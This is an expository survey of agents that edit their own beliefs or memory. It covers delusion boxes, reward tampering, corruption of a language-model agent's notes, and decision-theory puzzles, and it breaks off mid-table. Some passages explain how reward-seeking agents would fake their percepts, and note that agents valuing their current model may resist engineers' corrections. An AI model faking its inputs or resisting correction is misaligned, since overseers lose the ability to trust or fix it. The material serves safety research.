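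For each environment, the agent adds up the weights of all the steps at which that environment would produce $m$. An environment that always produces $m$ keeps its full prior weight, while one that runs through every possible memory without repetition and reaches $m$ at step $T$ keeps only a fraction $\gamma_T/\Gamma$.

The weights have to favour some steps over others, because equal weights on infinitely many steps would not have a finite sum. But this builds in a preference for early steps that no evidence supports. If $\gamma_t = 0.9^t$, an environment that produces $m$ only at step 3 gets about 17 times the weight of an equally simple one that produces it only at step 30.

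An agent that also acts runs into a regress. To choose an action, it has to predict what it will do at the next step. Its later self may not remember the present step, so that later self will have to consider every past that could have led to its memory, including what its earlier self would have done. The agent is that earlier self, and it is still deciding what to do. AIXI avoids this regress because it knows its past.

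Orseau and Ring avoid the circularity by treating all sequences of past actions as equally likely. With $|A|$ possible actions, each sequence of $t$ actions has weight $1/|A|^t$. This gives the probability of $m$ a definite value, but the agent ignores what it knows about itself. A past in which the river agent crossed an untested bridge counts as much as one in which it took the detour, even though the check in Theorem 1 would rule out the crossing.

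The formula can also make an agent distrust an accurate record. Suppose its memory holds a patternless string of 100 zeros and ones. The string may be a record of the agent's own actions, each copied into memory by the environment, or it may be built into the environment and always shown. The chance that the agent took exactly those actions is about $2^{-100}$, and the prior weight of an environment with that string built in is roughly the same. But the copying environment produces the string only at one step, after exactly 100 actions, while the other produces it at every step. With $\gamma_t = 0.9^t$, this difference alone favours the built-in string by a factor of more than 300,000.

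A discount that falls more slowly would greatly shrink this factor. Orseau and Ring leave the choice open and suggest there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

### The road to Shangri La

Frank Arntzenius devised a simpler case that still divides philosophers. A fair coin decides whether a traveller goes to Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by the sea, the guardians replace her memories of the sea with memories of the mountains as she enters. Suppose the coin sends her by the mountains. On the way, she is certain of her route. Once inside, she remembers the mountains, but she would have those memories whichever way she came. Arntzenius concluded that her confidence that she came by the mountains should fall from 1 to 1/2, even though nobody has altered her memory and she has learned nothing new.

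Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot produce this result, because it never lowers a probability of 1. Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* discusses an alternative that several philosophers have proposed, partly to deal with lost evidence. In its simplest form, a person has a fixed initial probability function, the "ur-prior", and at each moment conditions it on all the evidence she then has. In Shangri La her evidence is equally likely on both routes, so she assigns each route a probability of 1/2. Orseau and Ring's formula for memory states is similar, since it starts from a fixed prior and uses only the present memory.

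*What if I went by the Sea?* defends the opposite view, that someone who came by the mountains should remain confident that she did, even though the sea route would have left her with the same evidence. Schwarz's *Shangri La Variations* clarifies the disagreement by asking how the traveller should plan to change her beliefs. He supposes that passing through the gate makes her new belief about the route independent of her old one. She must then arrive with the same belief whichever way she came, but she can choose that belief in advance.

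Before the coin lands, the traveller's best plan is to become unsure of her route. Measured by squared distance from the truth, a belief of 1/2 has an expected inaccuracy of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for certainty that she came by the mountains. Once she is on the mountain path, certainty has an expected inaccuracy of 0, and she will wish she had planned to stay certain. Schwarz accepts both answers, because the best plan depends on what she knows at the time. He thinks that if she plans on the mountain path to stay certain, she would still know in Shangri La which way she came, though she would have no evidence for it.

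He also considers engineers who are building a robot for the same journey. The gate will erase any ordinary record of the robot's route, and they have to program its beliefs before the coin is tossed. They should make it unsure which way it came. If the robot could change its own program, it could wait until it was on the mountain path and then set itself to believe on arrival that it came that way. This would be a good change by its present beliefs, because the new setting would carry accurate information through the gate.

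The traveller's loss of confidence shows that the mere possibility of tampering can do harm. The river agent has the same problem if it thinks the vandal has a 0.7 chance of reaching its record. After reading "sound", it assigns a probability of only 0.68 to the bridge being sound, so it takes the detour. If the bridge is sound, the agent loses 0.3, even if the vandal never came.

### A small memory that nothing else can reach

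One possible defence is to give the agent a small secure memory that nothing in its environment can read or modify. The agent could store a secret key there and keep its main record in ordinary storage. It can attach an authentication code to each entry, which is a short tag computed from the entry and the key. Whenever it reads an entry, it recomputes the tag and checks that the two match. A vandal who changes "unsound" to "sound" without the key can't produce the matching tag, so the agent can reject the entry.

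The tags would stop the forgery in Orseau and Ring's truncation trick, which changes the last percept. Plain deletion is harder to catch, because the remaining entries still have valid tags. To detect it, the agent could also use the secure memory to keep a count of its entries. Neither measure would restore what the vandal deleted.

A secure memory works only if part of the agent cannot be altered from outside. Orseau and Ring object to encryption in general on these grounds. Because the memory is inside the environment, an agent can encrypt its record only where the environment gives it some control over what its memory contains, and not every environment does. Similarly, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that an agent in the real world is safe from outside modification, and he recommends spending significant resources on defending it.

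He also wants the agent to have a private source of random values, so that other agents cannot predict it. In his design, the agent chooses at random only when it expects more utility from doing so than from any definite action. An opponent that could read the random values in advance would remove that benefit.

*Secure Agentic AI and Multimodal Intelligence in 6G Communication Systems* (2026) recommends related defences for working systems: authenticated memory updates, explicit control over who may write to memory, records of where information came from, a way to restore corrupted entries, and a procedure for handling contradictions between stored and fresh evidence. Cryptographic tags alone would not settle such contradictions, because an entry can be authentic and still be wrong.

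### Corrupting a language model's notes

In *Don't Lose the Thread*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone alters the notes of an agent built on a language model. Such an agent normally works from a growing transcript of its reasoning, its searches and the pages it has read. Zhu and colleagues gave it two extra tools. One lets it write notes on its plan and the facts it has verified. The other lets it clear the transcript and continue with only its instructions, the original question and its notes.

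Letting an agent forget in this way can be useful. On GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, an agent trained to use these tools read an average of 136,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, while an agent on the same base model without the tools read 1,078,000. The trained agent answered 42.8 per cent of the questions correctly and the other 19.4 per cent, though much of the difference came from the training.

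For the corruption test, Zhu and colleagues took attempts that had otherwise succeeded, changed entries in the notes by hand and watched whether the agent noticed. The results depended on when they made the change:

- **Just after the agent had written its plan.** The agent adopted the altered plan without objection and followed it to the end. It had not yet gathered any evidence that could have made the plan look wrong.
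- **Several steps after it had verified a fact.** The agent often noticed that the altered fact was inconsistent with the search results and pages still in its transcript, but it did not do so reliably.
- **After it had cleared the transcript.** When they altered a fact that the agent had recorded before the reset, it never recovered.

The study was qualitative, and Zhu and colleagues did not report how often the agent detected a change, so the test does not show how large the risk is. It does support the simple explanation that the agent could catch a false note only while it had something independent to compare it with. In the first case, an agent could also have asked whether it would have written such a plan, but a plausible forgery would pass that check, as in Orseau and Ring's model.

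Zhu and colleagues describe corruption after a reset as undetectable in principle, which is true if the agent reasons only from the information it still has. But the agent could also check a fact by repeating the search that first established it, and they propose storing a pointer to the evidence with each fact to make this easier. An attacker who can alter the fact may also be able to alter the pointer, so this remedy works best if the attacker cannot write to both.

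The trained agent rarely exposed itself to this danger. On average, it cleared its transcript only 0.21 times per attempt and used the note-taking tool about four times. An untrained version that only had instructions for using the tools cleared its transcript 4.3 times. Both versions cleared their transcripts about twice as often in failed attempts as in successful ones. Zhu and colleagues think this is because a struggling agent collects more clutter and so has more reason to clear it. If so, the agent is most likely to have lost the transcript it needs to check its notes when its work is already going badly. Losing the transcript would also make it harder for the agent to catch its own mistakes in the notes.

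## Goals that refer to the agent's own beliefs

The agent at the river wants to reach the town, and its beliefs matter to it only because they guide its choice of route, so it gains nothing by editing them. This no longer holds if utility depends directly on what the agent believes. Suppose the agent's goal includes a bonus of 0.2 for being at least 90 per cent sure that the bridge is sound. If it raises its belief from 0.6 to 0.99, it will cross and collect the bonus. By its current belief, crossing is worth 0.6, so the total is 0.8, compared with 0.7 for the detour. A realistic agent would therefore make the edit. Unlike the hedonistic agent, it judges the edit by its present goal, which places a value on the belief.

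Few designers would add such a bonus on purpose, but a designer might base an agent's reward on its beliefs to stop it from faking its percepts. People also enjoy looking forward to things, and they like to be right.

### The delusion box

An agent whose utility depends only on its percepts can often achieve high utility by faking them. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), model this with an imaginary "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. At each step the agent outputs an ordinary action and a small program $d$. When the environment produces a percept $e$, the agent receives $d(e)$ instead. At first $d$ leaves percepts unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any program.

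Ring and Orseau ask which agents would use the box. The simplest case is an agent that seeks reward, since it can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that its environment contains a delusion box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Trying the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, so the agent will use the box by the time that

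$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work earns 0.7 a step, the threshold is about 0.77. A real agent might start sooner, because the calculation assumes that honest work earns the maximum reward if there is no box and that trying to use a box that isn't there earns nothing.

A goal-seeking agent is even easier to tempt if its utility function recognises success only from the agent's observations. In Ring and Orseau's version, each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose the agent can walk to the town in ten steps, or use the box to produce the percepts that the utility function accepts as arrival in three. The agent will use the box if it thinks the probability that the box exists is above $2^{3-10}$, which is less than 1 per cent.

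An agent that wants to predict its percepts also uses the box, because it can feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent doesn't use it, because it can't fake new knowledge. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, not full proofs.

An agent that uses the box can still observe its environment and act in it. The reward-seeking agent can change only the reward part of its percept and still see everything else. In a second model, where the environment can rewrite the agent's code, the agent has a good reason to keep watching. Ring and Orseau consider a case where the agent either keeps its code or turns into a "simpleton" that always receives zero reward. Because the box supplies the maximum reward, the agent only has to keep its code intact, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

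Ring and Orseau point out that the Gödel machine would use the box too, since it can do so without changing its goal.

### Utility from an inferred state of the world

Hibbard proposed his model-based utility functions as a remedy. The agent first infers a model $q$ of the world from its history, and then computes utility from what the model implies about the state of the world:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h, z).$$

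Here $z$ is a possible sequence of hidden states, such as the agent's true location at each step. The agent scores each sequence and weights the score by the sequence's probability given everything the agent has done and observed.

Suppose the agent at the river wants to be in the town and tapes a photograph of the town over its camera. A utility function that depended only on the image would return 1. Hibbard's function also depends on the agent's actions, and the history records that the agent taped up the photograph. The model therefore implies that the agent is still at the river, so its utility stays low.

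Hibbard uses a small artificial world to illustrate why such an agent would want to see clearly. The world contains a switch that takes a new random setting every four steps and keeps it in between. At each step the agent guesses the next setting and scores 1 if it is right. It can either watch the switch or replace its view with one of its own choosing. If it watches, it guesses correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it replaces its view, it loses track of the switch and its average falls to 0.5, so it leaves its view alone.

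In another of his examples, the agent never sees the variable that determines its utility, but can infer it from two others that it does see. It again prefers accurate percepts because they make its inferences more reliable.

Hibbard offers these as examples and does not prove the result for a broad class of agents. He also notes that the incentive to keep observing depends on the agent having something left to learn. In a deterministic world, an agent with a perfect model could predict everything without observing it, so it would place no extra value on observation.

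The designer also has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard imagines a utility function that returns 1 when a person called John Smith is healthy. The agent then has to find John Smith and his health in its model, and it may find neither or pick the wrong thing. An agent with a well-specified goal can still fail if its model is wrong. Hibbard's note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. Hibbard regards such failures as much simpler than wireheading.

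This remedy makes utility depend on $q$, which is part of the agent. If the agent could install a model that always places it in the town, and the formula then used that model, the agent would score 1 without moving or faking its percepts.

### Which model computes the reward

In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues examine this problem with a reward function that takes the agent's belief state as input. A belief state summarizes the history and contains everything the agent's model needs to predict later percepts. It might be a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world.

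A reward function that depends on the agent's beliefs must account for how the model encodes them, since two models may write the same belief differently. Everitt and colleagues suppose that an agent is 90 per cent sure that the world is in state 1 and not state 2. One model encodes this as $(0.9, 0.1)$ and another as $(0.1, 0.9)$. In the river example, let state 1 be "in the town" and state 2 "not in the town", and let the reward be the first number in the list. The agent then earns 0.9 under the first model when it is 90 per cent sure that it has arrived, but under the second when it is 90 per cent sure that it has not.

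If the second model replaced the first, the agent would start avoiding the town instead of seeking it, even if both models made exactly the same predictions. For an agent whose goal concerns only the world, the replacement would be harmless, since it would choose the same actions with either model. The reversal could happen without tampering, because further training could also change how a model encodes its beliefs.

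Everitt and colleagues avoid the incentive to install a flattering model by having the agent plan with its current one. When the agent considers a later step, it predicts what belief state its current model would be in at that step and applies the reward function to that state. Installing a model that always outputs $(1, 0)$ would then gain the agent nothing directly. But the agent's later self will plan with whatever model it has by then, and there are two ways to deal with this.

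A "TI-considering" agent, a counterpart of the realistic agent, takes account of the change in its later behaviour. (TI stands for time-inconsistency, which means pursuing different objectives at different times.) Suppose that if the agent keeps its model, it will walk to the town, and the probability that it has arrived will be 0.9 under its current model, for a reward of 0.9. If the reversed model takes over, its later self will stay away, and the probability of arrival under the current model will be only 0.1. The agent would give up any amount of reward less than 0.8 to prevent the change.

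A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if its current model would also choose all its later actions. It expects 0.9 whether or not the reversed model takes over, so it has no reason to prevent or cause the change.

Claims 8 and 9 in the paper state these results in general form. According to Claim 8, a TI-considering agent with belief-based rewards may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model, which means preserving it as a way of getting reward. According to Claim 9, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the model. Everitt and colleagues derive both claims from diagrams in which arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. For the TI-considering agent, one such path runs from its action to its next model, then to its next action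 and finally to its reward. The TI-ignoring agent's diagram has no such path, which rules out the goal. A path shows only that an incentive is possible, which is why Claim 8 is worded with "may".

Both claims rest on two assumptions:

- **The reward function is fixed.** If the agent could change it, the agent could keep its objective in another way. It could accept the reversed model and make the reward function read the second number instead of the first.
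- **The predictive model is private.** The model and the belief states affect the world only through the agent's actions. A guard who could read the agent's confidence would break this assumption.

Claim 9 also requires the agent to plan as though its later selves would not treat their own models as information about the world. Otherwise, the agent might try to get the engineers to update its model, because their choice of a new one would reveal what they knew about the bridge.

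The choice between the two designs depends on which risk the designer considers worse. An agent that protects its model will guard it against accidents, but may also resist engineers who want to correct it. An agent that ignores changes to its model will let engineers correct it, but will take no precautions against damage. Everitt and colleagues describe the same trade-off for changes to reward functions. They note that an agent could consider changes to one component and ignore changes to the other. A designer could therefore, in principle, build an agent that guards its reward function but lets engineers retrain its model of the world.

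Belief-based rewards stop an agent from faking its percepts only if the reward function interprets the agent's belief states correctly. Otherwise the agent may find a belief state that is rewarded as success but doesn't represent it. The percepts must also show, at least sometimes, whether the agent is making progress, since a belief state cannot contain information that was never in the history.

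Everitt and colleagues give an example in which both conditions can hold. An agent in a grid of tiles has to bring diamonds to a goal area. It can step on a certain tile to add a fake diamond to its view, up to a limit of four, and trying to add a fifth clears them all. Because the view starts clear and can become clear again, keeping track of the real diamonds helps a model predict later views. A reward function that reads the model's beliefs about the real diamonds can then ignore the fake ones. Everitt and colleagues leave the question of whether training can produce beliefs this easy to read to later experiments.

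### Pleasure in looking forward

Designers can decide whether an artificial agent's beliefs affect its reward, but people's beliefs plainly affect their happiness. Someone who expects her holiday to go well enjoys the weeks before it. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005), an economics paper, asks which beliefs would make such a person happiest over her whole life. Optimism makes her happier while she waits, but she makes worse decisions because she acts on it.

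In the simplest version of their model, a person makes a choice in the first period and lives with the result in the second. If we leave out discounting, her well-being is

$$W = \tfrac12\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}[u] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[u].$$

The first term is the utility she looks forward to, according to her own beliefs. The second is the utility she will get on average, according to the true probabilities. Her beliefs determine her choice, and so affect both terms. She may misjudge how likely something is, but she can't believe in something impossible, such as winning a lottery without a ticket.

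Suppose the agent at the river had this kind of well-being and the probability that the bridge was sound was in fact 0.6. With an accurate belief, it takes the detour, looks forward to 0.7 and gets 0.7, so its well-being is 0.7. With a belief of 0.99, it crosses, looks forward to 0.99 and gets 0.6 on average, so its well-being is 0.795. The self-deception increases its well-being, although it makes the trip itself worse. If anticipation counted for less than about a quarter of well-being, instead of half, the accurate belief would be better.

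In this example a little optimism has no effect, because an agent with a belief of 0.65 still takes the detour and still looks forward to 0.7. Brunnermeier and Parker's main result is easier to see when the agent chooses an amount. Suppose a traveller with \$100 can bet any part of it, at even odds, that the bridge is sound. The true probability that it is sound is still 0.6. Her utility is $\ln(W/100)$, where $W$ is her final wealth in dollars, so ending with \$100 gives a utility of zero. If she believes the bridge is sound with probability $q$, where $q$ is at least 0.5, her best stake is $100(2q-1)$ dollars.

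| Belief | Stake | Utility she looks forward to | True expected utility | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | \$20 | 0.0201 | 0.0201 | 0.0201 |
| 0.61 | \$22 | 0.0244 | 0.0199 | 0.0222 |
| 0.62 | \$24 | 0.0291 | 0.0193 | 0.0242 |
| 0.82 | \$64 | 0.2218 | −0.1118 | 0.0550 |
| 0.95 | \$90 | 0.4946 | −0.5359 | −0.0206 |

Raising her belief from 0.60 to 0.61 adds about 0.0043 to what she looks forward to and lowers what she can really expect by only 0.0002. Raising it to 0.62 roughly doubles the gain but quadruples the loss. The loss starts small because \$20 is the best stake, so stakes close to it are almost as good. Economists call the gain "first-order" because it is roughly proportional to the size of the bias, and the loss "second-order" because it grows with the square of the bias. Some optimism is therefore better than none. The best belief here is about 0.82, and beyond that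 the worsening bet outweighs the extra pleasure.

Brunnermeier and Parker prove that if an asset has a positive expected excess return, an investor with optimal beliefs either invests more in it than an investor with accurate beliefs would or bets against it. They also find that such investors may buy lottery-like assets, which lose money on average but have a small chance of a large gain. In one example, everyone in the market has the same tastes, and the good outcome has a probability of 0.75. In equilibrium, 78 per cent of them believe the probability is 0.82 and bet on the good outcome, while the other 22 per cent believe it is 0.38 and bet against that outcome. Both groups are equally well off by the model's measure.

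The model fits evidence that people often overestimate their chances of success, and that they judge probabilities better when mistakes would hurt them more. But Brunnermeier and Parker note that accurate beliefs are best if people take no pleasure in anticipation, or if that pleasure doesn't count towards well-being. In their basic model, the only benefit of a distorted belief is the pleasure of holding it, because it never improves the person's choices.

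In their account, an unconscious process sets a person's beliefs, and the person doesn't know that they are biased. Applying the model to an agent that deliberately edits its own beliefs therefore extends it. Such an agent doesn't know the true probabilities, so it would have to use its present world model instead. The value of an edit would then be the average of its value under the new model and its value under the present model with foresight. At the river, this again gives 0.795.

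One difficulty with a deliberate edit, which the unconscious process avoids, is that the agent might remember making it, correct for the distortion and lose the pleasure. To keep the pleasure, the agent would have to erase its memory of the edit as well.

The other difficulty is knowing when to stop. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, the process sets a person's beliefs only once. But suppose the traveller with \$100 could edit her own beliefs, and considered a second edit after raising her belief to 0.82. She would now treat 0.82 as the true probability, and by the same calculation her best belief would be about 0.95. By her original beliefs, the second edit would leave her with less well-being than if she had never deceived herself. If she foresaw this, she would want to make the first edit and then remove her power to make any more.

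### Wanting to be right

An agent that values accuracy might seem safe from self-deception. Suppose it measures inaccuracy by the squared distance between its belief and the truth, as before. If it now gives the bridge a probability $p$ of being sound and considers changing its belief to $q$, it expects an inaccuracy of

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $q$, and the second is zero only when $q = p$. So the agent always expects its current belief to score better than any other it could adopt without new evidence. Changing a belief from 0.6 to 0.99, for example, adds $0.39^2$, or about 0.15.

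Not every measure of accuracy has this property. If the agent used plain distance instead of squared distance, it would expect an inaccuracy of 0.48 if it kept its present belief and 0.4 if it made itself certain that the bridge was sound. It would therefore make itself certain without having learned anything.

If accuracy is measured suitably, an agent that wants accurate beliefs will also want to update them by Bayes' rule. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalization*, prove that under certain conditions, this is the only updating method that maximises the expected value of one's beliefs, where that value depends on the beliefs and the true state of the world. For example, an agent that waits for the lorry and updates by Bayes' rule expects an inaccuracy of about 0.086. If it planned to raise its credence to 0.99 after a safe crossing, instead of the 0.86 that Bayes' rule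 gives, it would expect an inaccuracy of about 0.098.

These results assume that adopting a belief does not change the facts it is about. In 2013 Greaves examined what happens without that assumption. In one of her cases, Alice hopes for a promotion, but her insecure boss prefers people who lack confidence, and she can't hide what she thinks. If she believes with probability $x$ that she will get the promotion, her chance of getting it is $1-x$. Her expected inaccuracy is then

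$$(1-x)(1-x)^2 + x \cdot x^2 = 1 - 3x + 3x^2,$$

which is lowest at $x = 1/2$. This is also the only belief that matches the chance it produces. If Alice believed 0.8, her chance would be 0.2 and she would have good evidence that she was overconfident.

In another case, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals the probability $x$ that he assigns to it. Any $x$ therefore matches his actual chance, but his expected inaccuracy is $x(1-x)$, which is 0.25 at $x = 1/2$ and zero at both extremes. If he cared only about accuracy, being certain that he will fall would be as good as being certain that he will make it across. Starting from 0.6, he could reduce his expected inaccuracy by moving to either extreme, without any evidence for the change.

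In the hardest of Greaves's cases, Emily can plainly see a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse nearby. They can read her mind, and each will come out with a chance of $1 - q/2$, where $q$ is her degree of belief that there is a child in front of her. If she believes what she sees, each of the ten has an even chance of coming out. She then does best to give each a probability of 1/2, and her expected inaccuracy is 0.25 per child, or 2.5 in total. If she instead becomes certain that there is no child in front of her, her inaccuracy about that child is 1, the maximum. But all ten others will then certainly come out, and she can predict this perfectly, so her total inaccuracy is 1 rather than 2.5.

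With $n$ children in the summerhouse, her total expected inaccuracy is

$$(1-q)^2 + n\,\frac{q}{2}\Bigl(1-\frac{q}{2}\Bigr),$$

provided that she gives each of them the right chance of coming out. If $n$ is less than four, she does best to believe her eyes. At exactly four, the total is 1 whatever she believes about the child in front of her. With more than four, she does best to deny that the child is there.

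Most people would call this denial irrational, however well it scores. Greaves compared several rules for choosing beliefs, modelled on rival theories of how to choose actions. She found that one rule, which considers what a belief would cause, handles most cases well, but none of the rules seemed to give the intuitive answer in every case like Emily's.

Some philosophers reply that beliefs should fit the world, whereas actions are supposed to change it. On this view, Emily should compare possible beliefs against the same facts, without counting it in a belief's favour that holding it would make other facts easier to predict. Denying that the child is there fails this test, because with the facts held fixed she would do better to admit it. Believing that the child is there and giving each of the other ten an even chance passes, as does a belief of 1/2 for Alice and any belief at all for Bob.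 Critics answer that the test departs from the ordinary way of calculating expected utility, which counts the effects of a choice. They argue that the accuracy-based case for updating by Bayes' rule needs the same departure, so defenders of that case have to justify it.

Whichever side is right about rational belief, an agent that can edit its own beliefs has to treat each edit as an action. In Emily's place, such an agent would delete its belief that the child is there if its utility function were total accuracy and it calculated the effects of edits as it does those of other actions. It might also change the world to suit its beliefs. At the river, it could demolish the bridge, which would reduce its expected inaccuracy about the bridge from 0.24 to almost nothing.

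## When others, or one's later self, respond to what one believes

An agent can have a reason to edit its beliefs or memory even if its goal refers to neither. The argument that such edits bring no gain assumed that the world responds only to the agent's outward actions and that the agent's preferences stay the same. Both assumptions often fail for people. A robber may treat a victim differently if she can't remember the combination of her safe. And someone who plans to start work tomorrow may want to keep discouraging news from her later self, who may be less willing to do it.

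### The robber and the safe

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a case he called "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children one by one unless he opens his safe. The police are coming, but not soon enough. Opening the safe may not save the family either, because the robber might kill them to stop them identifying him. So the man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. He says that he loves his children and invites the robber to kill them. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber gains nothing by carrying them out and may as well leave.

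The drug changes how the man makes decisions. A simpler variant changes only his memory. Suppose he can erase the combination, and the robber can tell that he has done so. Keeping the combination is worth 0.2 to him. If he erases it, the robber leaves with probability 0.8, which is worth 0.9, and otherwise stays, which is worth 0.1. Erasing is therefore worth

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74,$$

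and he erases it. He would do the same whenever the robber's chance of leaving was above one in eight.

If the robber responded only to what the man did, a firm rule never to open the safe would work as well as forgetting the combination, since the safe would stay shut either way. But the robber knows that a man who remembers it might still give in. The proof of Theorem 16 assumed that the agent's choice between two possible successors would not change the probabilities of the next percept. Here the choice does change those probabilities, so an unmodified agent can no longer match everything a modified one could achieve.

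The man might also pretend to have forgotten. If the robber believes him with probability $q$ and otherwise forces him to open the safe, pretending is worth $0.9q + 0.2(1-q)$. This is better than really forgetting only if $q$ is above about 0.77. Parfit often simplifies such cases by imagining "transparent" people, who can't deceive one another and so can seem to have forgotten only if they really have.

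Other people's responses can also make a false belief worth having, as with the job candidate, mentioned earlier, who talks herself into confidence before an interview. The job is worth 1 to her, and she has an offer of another job worth 0.4, which she must accept or refuse before the interview. With a realistic view of her chances, she would seem hesitant and succeed with probability 0.3, so she would take the other job. If she makes herself 90 per cent sure of success, she will refuse the other job and impress the interviewers enough to raise her chance to 0.5. By her present beliefs, the edit is worth 0.5, which is more than the other job's 0.4, so she should make it, even though she will then greatly overestimate her chances.

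Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, give three reasons why people value a good opinion of themselves. One is that people can more easily convince others that they have a quality if they believe it themselves. The others are that self-confidence is pleasant and that it helps people persevere.

### What the robbery refutes

It is easy to confuse two claims about rational agents:

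- A rational agent never alters its beliefs or memory except by learning.
- A rational agent makes only those alterations that its present beliefs and goals favour.

The robbery refutes the claim that a rational agent never makes such alterations, but it is consistent with the claim about present beliefs and goals. When the man decides to erase the combination, he still remembers it, has a reasonable view of what the robber will do, and wants his family to survive. He chooses to forget because of these beliefs and goals. The realistic value function gives the right answer here, provided the world model $\rho$ includes the robber's response to the erasure.

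Under Theorem 16, when an optimal agent modifies itself, the modified agent does as well as the original would have done after every percept that might arrive. This guarantee also fails in the robbery. If the robber stays, the owner may want to open the safe and be unable to, and he would then have been better off remembering.

Parfit gave a starker example. Two people share a desert island, and one of them has a bomb that could destroy it. He makes himself someone who always carries out his threats, and so forces the other to work for him. The victim's best escape is to make himself someone who always ignores threats, and to believe that ignoring them is rational. This frees him until the other man forgets about the change and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The victim refuses, and they die. Parfit judged that the change was rational, because the risk was small compared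 with the likely benefit, but that the refusal was not.

David Gauthier disagreed with this kind of verdict. Darwall (2022) explains his argument through the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by breaking an agreement but both do better if both keep it. People disposed to keep such agreements will often do better, because others are willing to make agreements with them. Gauthier concluded that the correct theory of rational conduct requires people to keep these agreements and otherwise maximise their own utility. Parfit (2001) replied that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it.

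They agree that a person should acquire the useful disposition, so their dispute makes little difference to which changes an agent would choose. It matters more for what the agent should believe. If a belief is worth having because of how others respond to it, its usefulness is no evidence that it is true. For example, the job candidate's confidence wins over her interviewers whether or not she is competent.

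### An intention worth a million dollars

The robber has to guess what the man remembers, but in *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined a billionaire who can check what you intend. He offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention at midnight, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and you may change your mind once you have been paid.

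You would happily be ill for a day for a million dollars. But you know tonight that by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only cause you pain. If you plan to change your mind after passing the scan, you do not intend to drink, and the scanner will detect that.

Under the contract, you may not arrange an outside incentive to drink, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't. You also may not hire a hypnotist to implant the intention, or make yourself forget the main facts of the situation. Kavka has to forbid these tricks because any of them would remove the puzzle. The hitman would give you a reason to drink, and the hypnotist would give you the intention without a reason. If you forgot that payment doesn't depend on drinking, you could intend to drink in the ordinary way, accepting the illness to get the money.

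In the story, you also try to acquire this false belief honestly, hoping to find that earlier winners were the people who drank. But your nephew, a private investigator, discovers that nobody has received the offer before. Kavka concludes that reasons to act limit what people can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe. He notes that when an agent has good reason to intend something but not to do it, something has to give way, possibly the agent's correct belief that drinking is unnecessary.

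An agent that could modify itself, and whose contract allowed the tricks, would have several options. Let the money be worth 1 and the illness cost 0.01:

- If it leaves itself alone, it can't form the intention and gets 0.
- If it installs a rule to drink the toxin and can't remove it later, it gets the money and the illness, for a total of 0.99.
- If it replaces its memory of the terms with a false one that makes drinking a condition of payment, it will sincerely intend to drink at midnight. A friend can tell it the true terms at breakfast. It then keeps the money and leaves the toxin alone, for a total of 1.

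The last plan works only if the agent also forgets that it arranged the reminder, because otherwise it would foresee changing its mind. Editing memory can therefore achieve slightly more here than a fixed rule, since the scanner responds to what the agent believes at midnight and the agent can abandon that belief afterwards.

In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) built a mathematical model to find the best course of action and concluded that the model's solution is irrational. He thinks this failure reveals something about the nature of intention and the limits of mathematical modelling.

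### Staying ignorant to restrain a later self

A distorted belief can be useful even if only the agent's later self will respond to it, because that later self may want something different. Economists often model the impatience that creates such a conflict by supposing that a person multiplies every later payoff by a factor $\beta$ below 1 when she compares it with a payoff now. In the morning, a cigarette that evening and the harm it will do years later are both in the future, so she multiplies both by $\beta$, which doesn't affect how she compares them. In the evening, the pleasure is immediate, so she multiplies only the harm by $\beta$.

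Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, show that a person may refuse free information in order to restrain her later self. They study an agent who repeatedly decides whether to consume something that affects her future welfare. She doesn't know how large the effect is, but she can learn more. If she can't commit to what she will later consume and learn, she may stop learning while still unsure, because knowing the effect might lead her to consume more later.

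Suppose smoking gives a pleasure of 3, $\beta = 0.5$, and the harm is 1, 4 or 10. In the evening the person smokes if half the harm she expects is less than 3. In the morning she wants her evening self to smoke only if the full harm is less than 3.

| Harm | Probability | What she wants in the morning | What she does in the evening if she knows the harm | Value as judged in the morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
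| 1 | 0.1 | Smoke | Smoke | 2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | Abstain | Smoke | −1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | Abstain | Abstain | 0 |

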